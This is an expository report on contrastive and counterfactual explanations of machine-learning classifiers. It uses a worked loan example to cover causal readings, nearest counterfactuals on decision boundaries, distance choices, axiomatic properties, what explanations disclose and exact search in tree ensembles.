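# Contrastive Explanations of Machine-Learning Classifiers: What They Show About Decision Boundaries and When They Can Be Read Causally

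## What a contrastive explanation of a classifier is

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". For a machine-learning classifier, the answer is usually a changed version of the input that would have led the classifier to give the other result. Most of the interest in these explanations comes from decisions about people. Lenders, employers, hospitals and universities use classifiers to sort applicants and patients, and someone who gets the worse result may want to know why. "Had your income been higher, you would have got the loan" sounds like a causal claim, but developers normally compute it from the classifier alone, with no information about how incomes rise or what else changes when they do.

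A classifier is a function that assigns each input, described by its features, to a class. Most classifiers calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a simple example. A lender looks at two features, income and expenditure, and grants a cash loan if income minus expenditure is at least 1, in arbitrary units. An applicant with an income of 1 and an expenditure of 0.5 has a score of 0.5, so the lender refuses her.

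With income on the horizontal axis and expenditure on the vertical axis, the inputs that score exactly 1 form a straight line. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's output changes from one class to another. Everyone on the line or to the right of it gets the loan, and the applicant is slightly to the left. A commercial credit model may have hundreds of features and a boundary nobody could draw, but the idea is the same.

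If the applicant's income were 1.5 and her expenditure stayed at 0.5, she would score 1 and get the loan. The changed input (1.5, 0.5) is one of many counterfactual instances. She would also get the loan with an income of 1 and no expenditure, an income of 1.25 and an expenditure of 0.25, or an income of 40.

### Fact and foil

Philosophers studied questions of the form "why this rather than that?" well before anyone asked them about classifiers. They call the outcome that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil. Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts from the observation that the same event needs different explanations for different foils. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine when other countries with the same drought have none. The Indian government's failure to stock food reserves might explain that.

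One proposal for identifying the causes that explain a contrast is to explain the fact on its own and then note that it ruled out the foil. Lipton objects that fact and foil are often compatible. We can ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis (a late complication of syphilis), even though Smith's illness did not protect Jones. David Lewis had suggested instead that we cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. This condition admits too many causes. Smith's syphilis caused Smith's paresis and could never have caused Jones's, so Lewis's account wrongly counts it as explaining the contrast even if Jones had syphilis too.

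Lipton's answer borrows from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind a controlled experiment. Under his Difference Condition, an explanation of why the fact occurred rather than the foil must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast with Jones only if Jones did not have syphilis.

The loan rule behaves like Lipton's examples. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant but accepts two of her neighbours, one with an income of 1.5 and an expenditure of 0.5, the other with an income of 1 and no expenditure. Her income explains why the lender refused her and accepted the first neighbour, while her spending explains why it refused her and accepted the second. The explanation depends on which neighbour she is compared with, even though her own file is the same in both cases.

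Lipton admits that the condition is too simple as it stands. It needs an account of what counts as a counterpart and of what to do when several differences have opposing effects. It also works best with two actual cases to compare, and often there is only one. When the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls, for example, there is no second thermometer to compare it with. Lipton suggests that even the comparison with Jones is a substitute for comparing Smith with Smith as he would have been without the disease. We cannot observe that, so we use someone similar.

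The direct comparison is easy with a classifier, because anyone with access to the loan rule can resubmit the applicant's file with one number changed and see the new decision. This is a large part of the appeal of contrastive explanation in machine learning, at least for explaining a classifier's output.

### How the idea entered machine learning

An early version of contrastive explanation came from advertising. Firms used classifiers to screen web pages by their words, so that their ads would not appear on pornographic or hateful pages. When a classifier blocked a page, someone had to be able to explain why. Martens and Provost (2011) took up this problem in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*. The published version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defines an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the page's class, with no smaller subset of them being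 enough to change it. For one page classified as adult content, the set had six words, including "welcome". This looked like a mistake until the researchers recalled that adult sites often open by welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age.

The example also illustrates Martens and Provost's distinction between explaining how the model works and explaining how the world works. Their explanations directly explain the model, and they also help explain the world when the model reflects reality, as it did for "welcome".

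Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) took a different, legal route in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted an explanation that a company could give to a person affected by an automated decision without revealing how its system works. It was meant to help the person understand the decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better one. Their standard example is a person denied a loan on an annual income of £30,000 who would have been offered one on £45,000. In general form, a counterfactual explanation is a statement that the classifier returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values *and all other variables had remained constant*. Ideally, the change in values is as small as possible.

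Wachter and colleagues took this form from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to explain why somebody holds a belief: if *q* were false, *S* would not believe *p*. This statement is about *S*, so it can be true even when *q* has no bearing on *p*, as when someone trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. Similarly, an explanation of a classifier can be correct about the classifier even if the classifier is wrong about the world, and giving the explanation doesn't require knowing the causal structure of the world.

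Tim Miller's 2017 review covered research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) summarises its lesson for machine learning, which is that people usually ask why an event happened instead of some other event, rather than simply why it happened. The paper also describes both the word-removal method and the method of Wachter and colleagues as ways of computing contrastive explanations. This gave techniques with separate origins a common name and linked them to a philosophical tradition in which explaining meant giving causes.

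### Contrastive and counterfactual

Many writers now use "contrastive explanation" and "counterfactual explanation" as synonyms. Plečko and colleagues, for example, write "contrastive, or counterfactual, explanations". Others distinguish the two terms. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) uses "counterfactual instance" for any input that the classifier puts in the other class, and "contrastive explanation" for the one that minimises a cost function, a measure of how hard the change is. The choice of words matters less than the two places where the notions differ.

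Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. A counterfactual question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where Q did not happen, as in "Why did you refuse me rather than accept me?" A bi-factual question has the form "why P but Q?", where P happened in one case and Q happened in another, as in "Why did you refuse me but accept my neighbour?" A good answer to this second question need not mention anything hypothetical.

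The other gap opens up in logic. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, study classifiers whose features are all yes-or-no, and define a contrastive explanation as a set of the input's actual feature values that meets two conditions:

- switching all of them, with every other feature held fixed, changes the decision;
- switching only some of them does not.

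In one example, a lender rejects Alice, a woman who has a job and rents a flat in the city centre. The lender accepts only employed people who are also male or own property. Her not being male is one contrastive explanation of the rejection, and her not owning property is another. The first also shows that the rule is discriminatory. Her living in the city centre is not an explanation, because the rule does not depend on location.

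Liu and Lorini prove that every contrastive explanation in this sense has a corresponding true counterfactual, but that some true counterfactuals don't give contrastive explanations. For example, a classifier with two features might refuse an input only when both are "yes". If both features of a refused input had been "no", the decision would have been different. But changing either one would have been enough, so the pair is not minimal and does not count as a contrastive explanation. For a single feature, the two notions are equivalent.

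The idea of a minimal set also applies to the loan rule, but because income and expenditure are quantities, the test is whether *some* change to a feature would alter the decision. Changing income alone can alter it, and so can changing expenditure alone, so the pair is not minimal. The input (1.25, 0.25), which changes both, is still a valid counterfactual instance. Unlike a minimal set, which only identifies the features that suffice, a counterfactual instance also specifies how much they change.

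Miller therefore uses "contrastive" as the wider term, while Liu and Lorini use it as the stricter one. The wider usage is more helpful for comparing methods. In this usage, a contrastive explanation is any answer to "why this output rather than that one?", and a counterfactual explanation is a contrastive explanation that presents a changed input the classifier would have put in the other class.

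### The minimum about causal models

To say whether an explanation is causal one needs a way of writing causal assumptions down. The usual tool is a structural causal model. In the form that Plečko and colleagues use, it consists of observed variables, unobserved background factors, one equation for each observed variable saying how its direct causes and its background factors produce it, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Their model of the loan applicants has three equations. With a figure of 0.2 filled in, for illustration, for the effect of income on spending, they are:

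- income = background factor A
- expenditure = 0.2 × income + background factor B
- decision = "grant" if income − expenditure ≥ 1, otherwise "refuse"

Both background factors vary from person to person around an average of zero, so income and expenditure are best read as distances from a typical level. Only the last equation is the lender's, while the other two describe how people come to have the incomes and bills they report.

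A causal diagram shows the same model without the numbers. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation. Here, arrows run from income to expenditure and from each of them to the decision. A dashed two-headed arrow connects two variables whose background factors are related.

An intervention sets a variable from outside the model by replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. If an intervention sets income to 1.5, whatever used to determine income no longer affects it, but expenditure still responds to the new value because its own equation is still in place.

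Such a model gives a meaning to three levels of question, and they are easy to confuse because in ordinary English they sound alike.

Some questions are about which values tend to occur together in data. For example, what is the average expenditure among people whose income is 1.5? In this model, it is 0.2 × 1.5, or 0.3.

*What follows an intervention?* If everyone's income were set to 1.5, average expenditure would again be 0.3, but only because nothing in the model affects both income and spending. Suppose that living in an expensive city raises both people's pay and their bills. People who already earn 1.5 would then include many city dwellers with high bills, while people given an income of 1.5 would stay where they are, so the two averages would differ.

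A structural counterfactual is what would have happened to the same individual under an intervention. The applicant earns 1 and spends 0.5. The equation predicts that someone with her income spends 0.2, so her own background factor must be 0.3, perhaps because she has a large family. If we set her income to 1.5 and keep that factor fixed, the equation predicts 0.3, and adding her background factor of 0.3 gives an expenditure of 0.6.

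The word "counterfactual" has now appeared in two senses, and the phrase "had your income been 1.5" can introduce either. The counterfactual instance (1.5, 0.5) keeps the applicant's expenditure at 0.5, because Wachter and colleagues' definition holds every other variable constant. The structural counterfactual changes her expenditure to 0.6, because expenditure depends on income in this model.

Miller's formal account of contrastive explanation belongs to this causal framework and builds on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation. McAreavey and Liu (2023) restate it in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*. A contrastive cause is a pair of different values for the same variable or variables. The actual value must be part of a cause of the fact, and the other value must be part of a cause of the foil in some version of the model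 that an intervention produces. For the refused applicant, an income of 1 paired with an income of 1.5 would qualify. The requirement that the values differ formalizes Lipton's Difference Condition. This definition applies only once someone has specified a causal model.

### The claim that these explanations are not causal

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) describes counterfactuals as the gold standard for explaining data-driven systems. It warns, however, that counterfactual explanations resemble causal insights but should not be treated as causal unless they were generated with a causal model. Otherwise, it says, people should read them as "descriptors of a decision boundary used by a predictive system".

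On this view, whether an explanation can be read causally depends on how it was produced, not on its wording. One analyst could produce the sentence "had your income been 1.5, you would have got the loan" by subtracting 0.5 from 1.5 and comparing the result with the threshold. Another could produce the same sentence from a structural causal model in which income has no effect on spending. According to Sokol and Flach, the applicant could read the second explanation causally, but the first only as a report of where the boundary lies. The warning applies to both model-driven counterfactual instances (artificial points built by searching the classifier) and data-driven ones (real cases taken from a data set).

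The warning stems from Sokol and Flach's view that researchers on explainable AI use the word "cause" loosely. One popular definition of explainability, which Miller adopted, is how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Sokol and Flach would keep "cause" for what someone derives from a causal model and use "reason" for what someone learns purely by observing how a model behaves. In the applicant's case, a reason for the refusal is that an income of 1 was too low beside an expenditure of 0.5. Anyone could establish this by feeding the lender's program a series of files and noting which ones it accepts. Calling her income a cause, in their sense, would also require a causal model.

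The method's developers had said something similar. Wachter and colleagues stated from the start that their approach does not rely on knowledge of the world's causal structure. Mittelstadt and colleagues noted that the counterfactual cases in such explanations are not equivalent to those used to assess causality, since the model and its available features limit which alternatives can come up. Sokol and Flach turn this observation into a rule for reading an explanation. Their wording, however, leaves unclear whether the causal insight would concern the lender's answer or the applicant's finances, and the main objections to the rule start from this ambiguity.

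## How the nearest counterfactual locates the decision boundary

If a counterfactual explanation describes the decision boundary, as Sokol and Flach hold, how well it does so depends on which changed input the applicant sees. An income of 40 would get her the loan, but she learns almost nothing about where the boundary is from a figure that large. She learns far more from the closest input that the lender would accept, because it has to lie on the boundary. Most methods try to find that input.

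### The problem and the margin

Let *x* be the original input, *f* the classifier and *d* a measure of distance between inputs. The problem is then to

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) over all inputs *x′* for which *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reserves the word "counterfactual" for solutions to this problem and calls any other input in a different class an "alternative". Many writers use the word more loosely, so this report uses two terms. A valid counterfactual is any input that the classifier puts in the other class. It is also a nearest counterfactual if someone has proved that no input in the other class is closer to *x*.

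In *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) write the score, *h*(*x*), so that its threshold is zero. For the loan rule, *h* is income − expenditure − 1, and the lender grants the loan when *h* is at least zero. They define the margin of *x* as its distance from the boundary, where *h* equals zero. Any input closer to *x* than that is in the same class as *x*.

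Let *x′* be any input that gets the other answer. On the straight line from *x* to *x′*, the score is below zero at *x* and at least zero at *x′*. If the score is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere along the line. That point is on the boundary, and it is no farther from *x* than *x′* is. A nearest counterfactual therefore lies on the boundary, at a distance from *x* equal to the margin.

This argument assumes that inputs exactly on the boundary belong to the other class. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) makes this assumption for linear classifiers but calls it debatable. Under the loan rule, it holds for refused applicants, because an *h* of exactly zero gets the loan. An accepted applicant who asks for the smallest change that would have led to refusal has no nearest counterfactual, because an *h* of −0.01 means refusal, but so does −0.001, which is closer,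 and so on without end. In practice, a point just across the boundary is good enough.

Continuity also matters. A decision tree's score jumps between values, so the nearest acceptable input can score well above the threshold. With yes-or-no features, there are no inputs between one combination and the next, so the nearest counterfactual is the most similar combination that gets the other classification.

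A small margin may reflect the classifier as much as the applicant. Veglianti and colleagues argue that when a classifier overfits, or fits the noise in its training data, its boundary becomes convoluted and passes closer to the training cases. Classifiers of similar accuracy can also differ greatly in how easily their predictions change. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, ran the same limited search on pairs of neural networks. On images of handwritten digits, two networks whose accuracy differed by one percentage point differed by 65 points in how often the search changed the prediction. Some of that gap could come from differences in how the networks represent images. But when the researchers kept the representation fixed and varied only the final layer, the search results still shifted while accuracy barely changed.

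### Why the change runs perpendicular to the boundary

With ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the nearest counterfactual also gives the direction of the shortest path to the boundary. Researchers worked this out while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. *DeepFool* (2015) shows that when the score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the smallest change that alters the answer is perpendicular to the boundary. Its length is the gap between the score and the decision threshold, divided by the length of the weight vector.

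The loan rule gives income a weight of 1 and expenditure a weight of −1, so the weight vector has length √2. The applicant's score is 0.5 too low, which puts her 0.5/√2, or about 0.354, from the boundary. Moving that distance at right angles to the boundary means raising her income by 0.25 and cutting her expenditure by 0.25. The nearest counterfactual is therefore an income of 1.25 and an expenditure of 0.25.

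Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the line from *x* to its nearest counterfactual also meets a curved boundary at right angles, provided the boundary is smooth. A sphere centred on *x* that expands until it touches the boundary will touch it at the nearest counterfactual. Since the sphere touches the boundary without crossing it, the two surfaces have the same tangent plane at that point. The sphere's radius is at right angles to this plane, so the line from *x* is at right angles to the boundary. Someone who knows *x* and its nearest counterfactual therefore knows how far away the boundary is and how it is tilted at the point of contact. For curved boundaries the simple formula for the distance becomes an approximation, which Gemou and colleagues compute by dividing the gap in the score by the length of the score's gradient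 at *x*.

Checking for a right angle can also show that a search stopped too early. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) applies this test to the changes that the original DeepFool algorithm produces and finds that they often don't meet the boundary at a right angle, so they cannot be the smallest possible. A change that passes the test may still not be the smallest, because a curved boundary can have several points, at different distances from *x*, where the line from *x* meets it at a right angle.

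Corners are an exception because the boundary has no single perpendicular there. If a lender required an income of at least 1.5 and an expenditure of at most 0.2, for example, the applicant's nearest counterfactual would be the corner where the two limits meet.

### One boundary, several explanations

Euclidean distance treats a unit of income and a unit of expenditure as equally large changes. The lender could just as well measure distance another way, or rule out some changes. The applicant would then get a different explanation of the same decision.

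| What counts as nearest | Income | Expenditure | What the applicant hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, equal scales | 1.25 | 0.25 | Earn 0.25 more and spend 0.25 less |
| Only income may change | 1.5 | 0.5 | Earn 0.5 more |
| Squared changes in income cost four times as much | 1.1 | 0.1 | Earn 0.1 more and spend 0.4 less |

To calculate the last row, let *a* be the rise in income and *b* the cut in expenditure. To reach the boundary, *a* + *b* must equal 0.5, and the quantity to minimise is 4*a*² + *b*². At the minimum, 4*a* = *b*, so *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.4. This change is perpendicular to the boundary only if we draw the income axis at twice its original length.

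All three points lie on the same line, and all three statements about the lender's rule are true, but each shows the applicant a different part of the boundary. Constraints on which changes are realistic can also change the part she sees. If her rent kept her from spending less than 0.4, the nearest point under equal scales would be an income of 1.4 and an expenditure of 0.4. Strict enough constraints can leave no acceptable input.

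In practice, the scale for each feature usually comes from data about other people. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value and the median, and then adding up the results. By this measure, the nearest point on a straight boundary usually differs from the original in only one feature, so the explanation is short.

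For the loan rule, the nearest counterfactual changes whichever feature varies more among the lender's applicants. If incomes vary twice as much as expenditures, a rise of 0.5 in income counts as half the distance of an equal cut in spending, so the nearest counterfactual raises the applicant's income by 0.5. If expenditures vary twice as much as incomes, it cuts her spending to zero. If the two vary equally, every point on the boundary between these extremes is equally near, and she could receive any of them as the explanation.

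Exact ties of this sort are rare, but near-ties also cause problems. Two applicants with almost identical files can get explanations that have nothing in common, because a slight difference between them can change which feature gives the nearest counterfactual.

Wachter and colleagues tried three distances on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average result. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under plain squared Euclidean distance, the student needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. A large change in grades counted as small because exam scores cover a much wider range of numbers than grade averages do. When the researchers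 divided each feature by its standard deviation, or used their recommended distance, the student needed an exam score of 34 or 35, with little or no change in grades.

So for the same prediction by the same network, a student would have heard either "improve your grades" or "improve your exam score," depending only on the units.

### Features that appear and features that do not

Each feature that a nearest counterfactual changes must make a difference to the classification, given the other changes. Suppose that a counterfactual changes an applicant's income and gender, but that changing her income alone would also get her accepted. Changing only her income would keep the input closer to her real file, so the original counterfactual was not the nearest. This reasoning requires that undoing a change always shortens the distance, which is true of the distances used so far.

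A valid counterfactual that isn't the nearest may change features that didn't affect the decision. Freiesleben describes an applicant who receives a counterfactual that is close but not nearest, in which her gender changes from female to male along with the features that did matter. Her gender played no part in the decision, but she would reasonably conclude that it had.

A feature's absence from the nearest counterfactual does not show that the classifier ignores it or gives it little weight. The explanation "earn 0.5 more" leaves out expenditure, which counts for just as much in the loan rule. In the law-school example, once Wachter and colleagues restricted race to its two recorded values, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white, with every distance measure tested, while those for white students never mentioned race. A white student who saw only their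 own explanation would have had no sign that the network used race.

As a remedy, Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) propose in *Alterfactual Explanations* to supplement the usual explanation with a version of the input that differs as much as possible from the original but has the same class and the same distance from the boundary. This is meant to show people what the classifier ignores, through statements such as "no matter what your skin colour is, the decision would not change". Their formal definition does not guarantee this, however. Under the loan rule, an applicant with an income of 5 and an expenditure of 4.5 is exactly as far from the boundary as the original applicant, although both features matter. To show that a feature is irrelevant, one has to vary it on its own.

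Leaving out features that people cannot change may make an explanation more useful as advice, but it can also hide discrimination. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that people could believe a decision depended on things they could control when it depended largely on race. They compare counterfactual explanations with the "principal reasons" that US credit law requires lenders to give. Official guidance suggests finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with the average successful applicant or the average of all applicants, instead of with the decision boundary. If an applicant has a past bankruptcy and a slightly low income, the lender might then cite the bankruptcy, whereas the nearest counterfactual would change only the income.

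### Which properties can hold together

One could hope to settle which explanation is right by writing down what a good explanation must do. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, examine nine properties of this kind. They assume that each feature has a finite number of possible values, so the loan rule would fit their framework only if the lender sorted incomes and expenditures into bands. An explanation, for them, is a set of feature values. The properties are:

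- *Success*: there is always at least one explanation.
- *Non-triviality*: no explanation is empty.
- *Equivalence*: inputs in the same class get the same explanations.
- *Feasibility*: an explanation contains only values that the input has.
- *Coreness*: an explanation contains only values that every input in the class has.
- *Sceptical validity*: replacing all the values in the explanation, with any others, changes the input's class.
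- *Novelty*: an explanation contains only values that the input lacks.
- *Strong validity*: no input with these values is in the original class.
- *Weak validity*: putting these values into the input changes its class.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of these properties are impossible. Feasibility and weak validity, for instance, conflict because giving an input values it already has cannot change its class. The conflict between success, novelty and strong validity is less obvious. For example, a stairwell lamp is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, and both are now down. Putting one switch up would turn the lamp on, but "this switch is up" does not guarantee light, since the lamp is off when both are up. No set of new values guarantees a different result, so a method that requires such a guarantee must sometimes give no explanation.

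All seven impossible combinations include Success, so each conflict disappears if we accept that some decisions will have no explanation of the desired kind.

The compatible combinations lead to five types of explanation. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate them with a classifier that chooses an outing for a friend. It picks the beach on hot days. It picks the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

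| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Any input without these values is in another class | "Hot", for the beach |
| Local necessary reason | Replacing these values of this input with any others changes its class | "Mild", for a climber on a mild day |
| Global sufficient reason | Any input with these values is in another class | "Freezing and skiing", against the cinema |
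| Sceptical sufficient reason | As above, and this input has none of the values | "Hot", for a reader on a freezing day |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Putting these new values into this input changes its class, whatever they do elsewhere | "Skiing", for a reader on a freezing day |

"Skiing" is only a credulous reason because a skier on a mild day still goes to the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including every method that minimises a distance, produce explanations of this weakest type. Similarly, earning 0.5 more would get this applicant the loan, but the resulting income of 1.5 would not be enough for someone who spends 0.8.

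Another of their theorems shows that a method has success, novelty and weak validity exactly when it picks the top items from some ranking that places class-changing sets of new values above everything else. Any distance provides such a ranking, and so does counting the changed features. The axioms therefore determine what type of explanation a person gets, but not which explanation of that type it should be.

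### The missing common scale

Barocas and colleagues object that the data cannot settle the matter either. They imagine two lenders whose training data lead them to scale features differently. The first treats $5,000 of annual income as equivalent to a year in the same job, and the second treats $10,000 as equivalent. Suppose both apply the same rule, and an applicant could qualify either by earning $7,500 more or by staying in her job for another year. For the first lender, the raise counts as a year and a half, so staying in the job is the smaller change. For the second, the raise counts as nine months, so it is the smaller change. Neither lender has made a mistake, because the spread of values among past applicants has no bearing on how hard it is for this applicant to earn more.

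This objection undermines the claim that one of the changes is *the* smallest, and therefore any suggestion that the lender took the explanation directly from the classifier. Both explanations are still true, since either change would get the applicant the loan.

The most natural reply is to measure distance by how hard a change would be for the person, in money, effort or time. Barocas and colleagues agree that this makes more sense than relying on the data. But the difficulty differs between people. Weighting income four times as heavily may suit an applicant with no prospect of a raise but not her neighbour, whose employer has just offered him overtime. Some researchers would therefore let applicants set the weights themselves, although applicants may struggle to state all their constraints. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*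 (2025) suggests more generally that what we want from a counterfactual may not fit the mathematical properties of a distance. For example, a distance is normally the same in both directions, but losing income is much easier than gaining it.

Another reply is to give people several different counterfactuals instead of a single best one, as Wachter and colleagues already suggested. Applicants can then use what they know about their own lives without having to explain it to a lender. *P$^2$CE* (2026) chooses the set systematically. It compares candidates by average change, largest change and number of features changed, and keeps those that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on another. When income and expenditure are on equal scales, this leaves the loan applicant with three options. She can earn 0.5 more, spend 0.5 less, or do half of each. The set is a much better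 answer than any one of the three, though the average and largest change still depend on how the lender scales income against expenditure.

Interactive tools let people try out changes. Barocas and colleagues regard such approaches as perhaps the most promising, but they also see why lenders would resist them. Each additional counterfactual reveals more of the boundary, and an outsider with enough of them could reconstruct the model.

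## How much of the boundary an explanation discloses

A single counterfactual can reveal very little of a lender's model, although lenders may worry that explanations reveal too much. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 1.5 and an expenditure of 0.5. She now knows the decision for an application with those values. She will probably infer more, for example that an income of 1.6 would also be enough, or that a neighbour who earns 1.5 and spends 0.4 would get the loan. Both inferences are correct under the loan rule, but she hasn't seen the rule. Whether she is entitled to make them depends on what she already knows about the classifier and on whether anyone has proved that the counterfactual is the nearest one.

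### A test for informative explanations

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a mathematical test. The person receiving the explanation starts with a set of classifiers she considers possible, such as all decision trees. When she learns the output for her own file, she rules out every classifier that would have given a different output, which leaves a set *P*. She then rules out every classifier in *P* for which the explanation would be false, which leaves a set *E*.

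The explanation is informative if it rules out something about how the classifier treats other people. More precisely, if we draw some other people at random, there must be a non-zero chance that some pattern of outputs for them was possible under *P* but is impossible under *E*.

Asking whether *E* is smaller than *P* would be too easy a test, because an explanation can rule out many models without telling the applicant anything about anyone else. A decision tree, for example, divides the inputs into boxes and gives the same score throughout each box, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the edges. If the applicant learns that the slope at her own file is zero, she can rule out every tree with an edge running exactly through her file. But for each tree she rules out, a nearly identical one remains, with that edge moved slightly to one side and the same outputs for everyone else in the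 sample.

Even so, the test is easy to pass, because an explanation only has to rule out one unlikely pattern. Günther and colleagues present it as a necessary condition for a useful explanation, not a sufficient one. The result also depends on what the recipient already knows, since someone who knows the loan rule learns nothing from any explanation of it.

### What valid and nearest counterfactuals rule out

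Günther and colleagues apply the test to several kinds of explanation. Their theorem on counterfactuals distinguishes "weak" ones, which only have to be valid, from "strong" ones, which must also be the nearest.

| What the applicant receives | What she knows about the classifier | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| A valid counterfactual | It is some continuous function, some differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | No |
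| A valid counterfactual | It is a tree with at most a given number of levels | Yes |
| A valid counterfactual and its score | Its score changes no faster than a given rate | Yes |
| A nearest counterfactual | It is some continuous function, some differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | Yes |

To prove the negative result, suppose the applicant learns that the input (1.5, 0.5) would get the loan. A continuous function can pass through any finite set of points, so for any pattern of decisions about a thousand other people, some continuous score produces that pattern while also refusing the applicant and accepting (1.5, 0.5). A sufficiently deep tree can do the same by giving each person a separate box. The explanation therefore rules out no pattern of decisions about the other people.

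Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of valid counterfactuals remains uninformative for these classes. If a hundred applicants each receive one, that adds two hundred points for the function to pass through, and a function that passes through all of them still exists.

The argument assumes that features vary continuously, so that a random person almost never has exactly the values in the counterfactual. If all the features are yes-or-no, as in Liu and Lorini's example of Alice, many people can share those values. A valid counterfactual then reveals the classifier's decision for all of them, so it passes the test.

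Knowing that the classifier is simple changes the result for continuous features too. Suppose the applicant knows that the lender uses a single cutoff on a single feature (a one-level decision tree). Her own file and (1.5, 0.5) differ only in income, so the cutoff must be on income, above 1 and no higher than 1.5. From this one counterfactual, she can conclude that everyone who earns at least 1.5 gets the loan.

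The general proof works by counting boxes. A tree with *K* levels has at most 2^*K* of them. Günther and colleagues construct a pattern of alternating decisions that uses up every box, leaving none for the counterfactual. The explanation therefore rules out a pattern that was possible before it was given. However, this may be of little use for a deep tree, because with 20 levels the pattern in the proof involves more than a million people.

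A limit on how fast the score can change gives a more practical guarantee. If the score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and the counterfactual scores *s* above the threshold, then every input within *s*/*L* of the counterfactual is also above the threshold. The score in the loan rule changes by at most √2 per unit. The input (2, 0.5) scores 0.5 above the threshold, so everyone within about 0.354 of it gets the loan. The input (1.5, 0.5) lies on the boundary, so its guaranteed region has a radius of zero. A counterfactual well inside the accepted region therefore guarantees a larger region than one at the edge.

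A nearest counterfactual needs no such limit. The applicant's nearest counterfactual is (1.25, 0.25), about 0.354 away from her file. If she knows it is the nearest, she knows the lender would refuse everyone whose file is closer to hers than that. A random sample may include such a person, and she can then rule out any pattern of decisions in which that person gets the loan.

But she has learned only about refusals around her own file. This does not guarantee that someone with an income of 1.3 and an expenditure of 0.2 would get the loan, although that person looks slightly safer than the counterfactual. Even if she knows that the boundary is smooth, and can therefore work out its tilt at the counterfactual, she doesn't know how far it continues in that direction. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a shallow tree and a random forest (a large set of trees that vote) that are both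 consistent with the same counterfactual. The tree's output stays the same near the counterfactual, while the forest's changes a very short distance from it.

The theorem treats contrived and ordinary continuous functions alike and concerns only what the applicant can conclude with certainty. One could fairly object that nobody expects a lender's model to be an arbitrary continuous function, and Günther and colleagues suggest extending the framework to conclusions that are very probable. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for tasks such as finding bugs, where an occasional wrong guess does little harm. They are concerned with high-stakes decisions, for which they propose supplementing the explanation with facts about the classifier, such as the depth of the tree or the stability of its answers. This seems right, because the applicant's guess about an income of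 1.6 may be reasonable, but it rests on assumptions about how lenders behave that the counterfactual cannot confirm.

### Can anyone guarantee the nearest counterfactual?

Günther and colleagues add, too sweepingly, that practical counterfactuals are never strong, because they come from search heuristics that cannot guarantee the smallest distance. If this were true, the positive result for nearest counterfactuals would have no application. But for a linear classifier with quantities as features, such as the loan rule, the formula for the distance to a straight boundary gives the nearest point without a search.

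Exact methods also exist for tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees and which developers often use for tabular data. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so if no tree has an income threshold between 1.2 and 1.4, the ensemble cannot distinguish incomes within that range. A solver therefore only has to consider a finite number of ranges for each feature, rather than infinitely many values. The number of combinations of ranges may still be enormous, but the solver can discard whole groups of them once it has shown that none could contain a closer counterfactual.

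Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, solved the problem this way within seconds. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compared that method with a new one and two others on ten data sets. For ensembles of 100 trees with up to five levels, Parmentier and Vidal's method and the new one each found the nearest counterfactual, with proof, in more than 99% of cases. On one common type of random forest, the new method's median time ranged from about 1 to 12 seconds across data sets. Heuristic methods are often far from optimal, and can recommend changes more than ten times as large as necessary.

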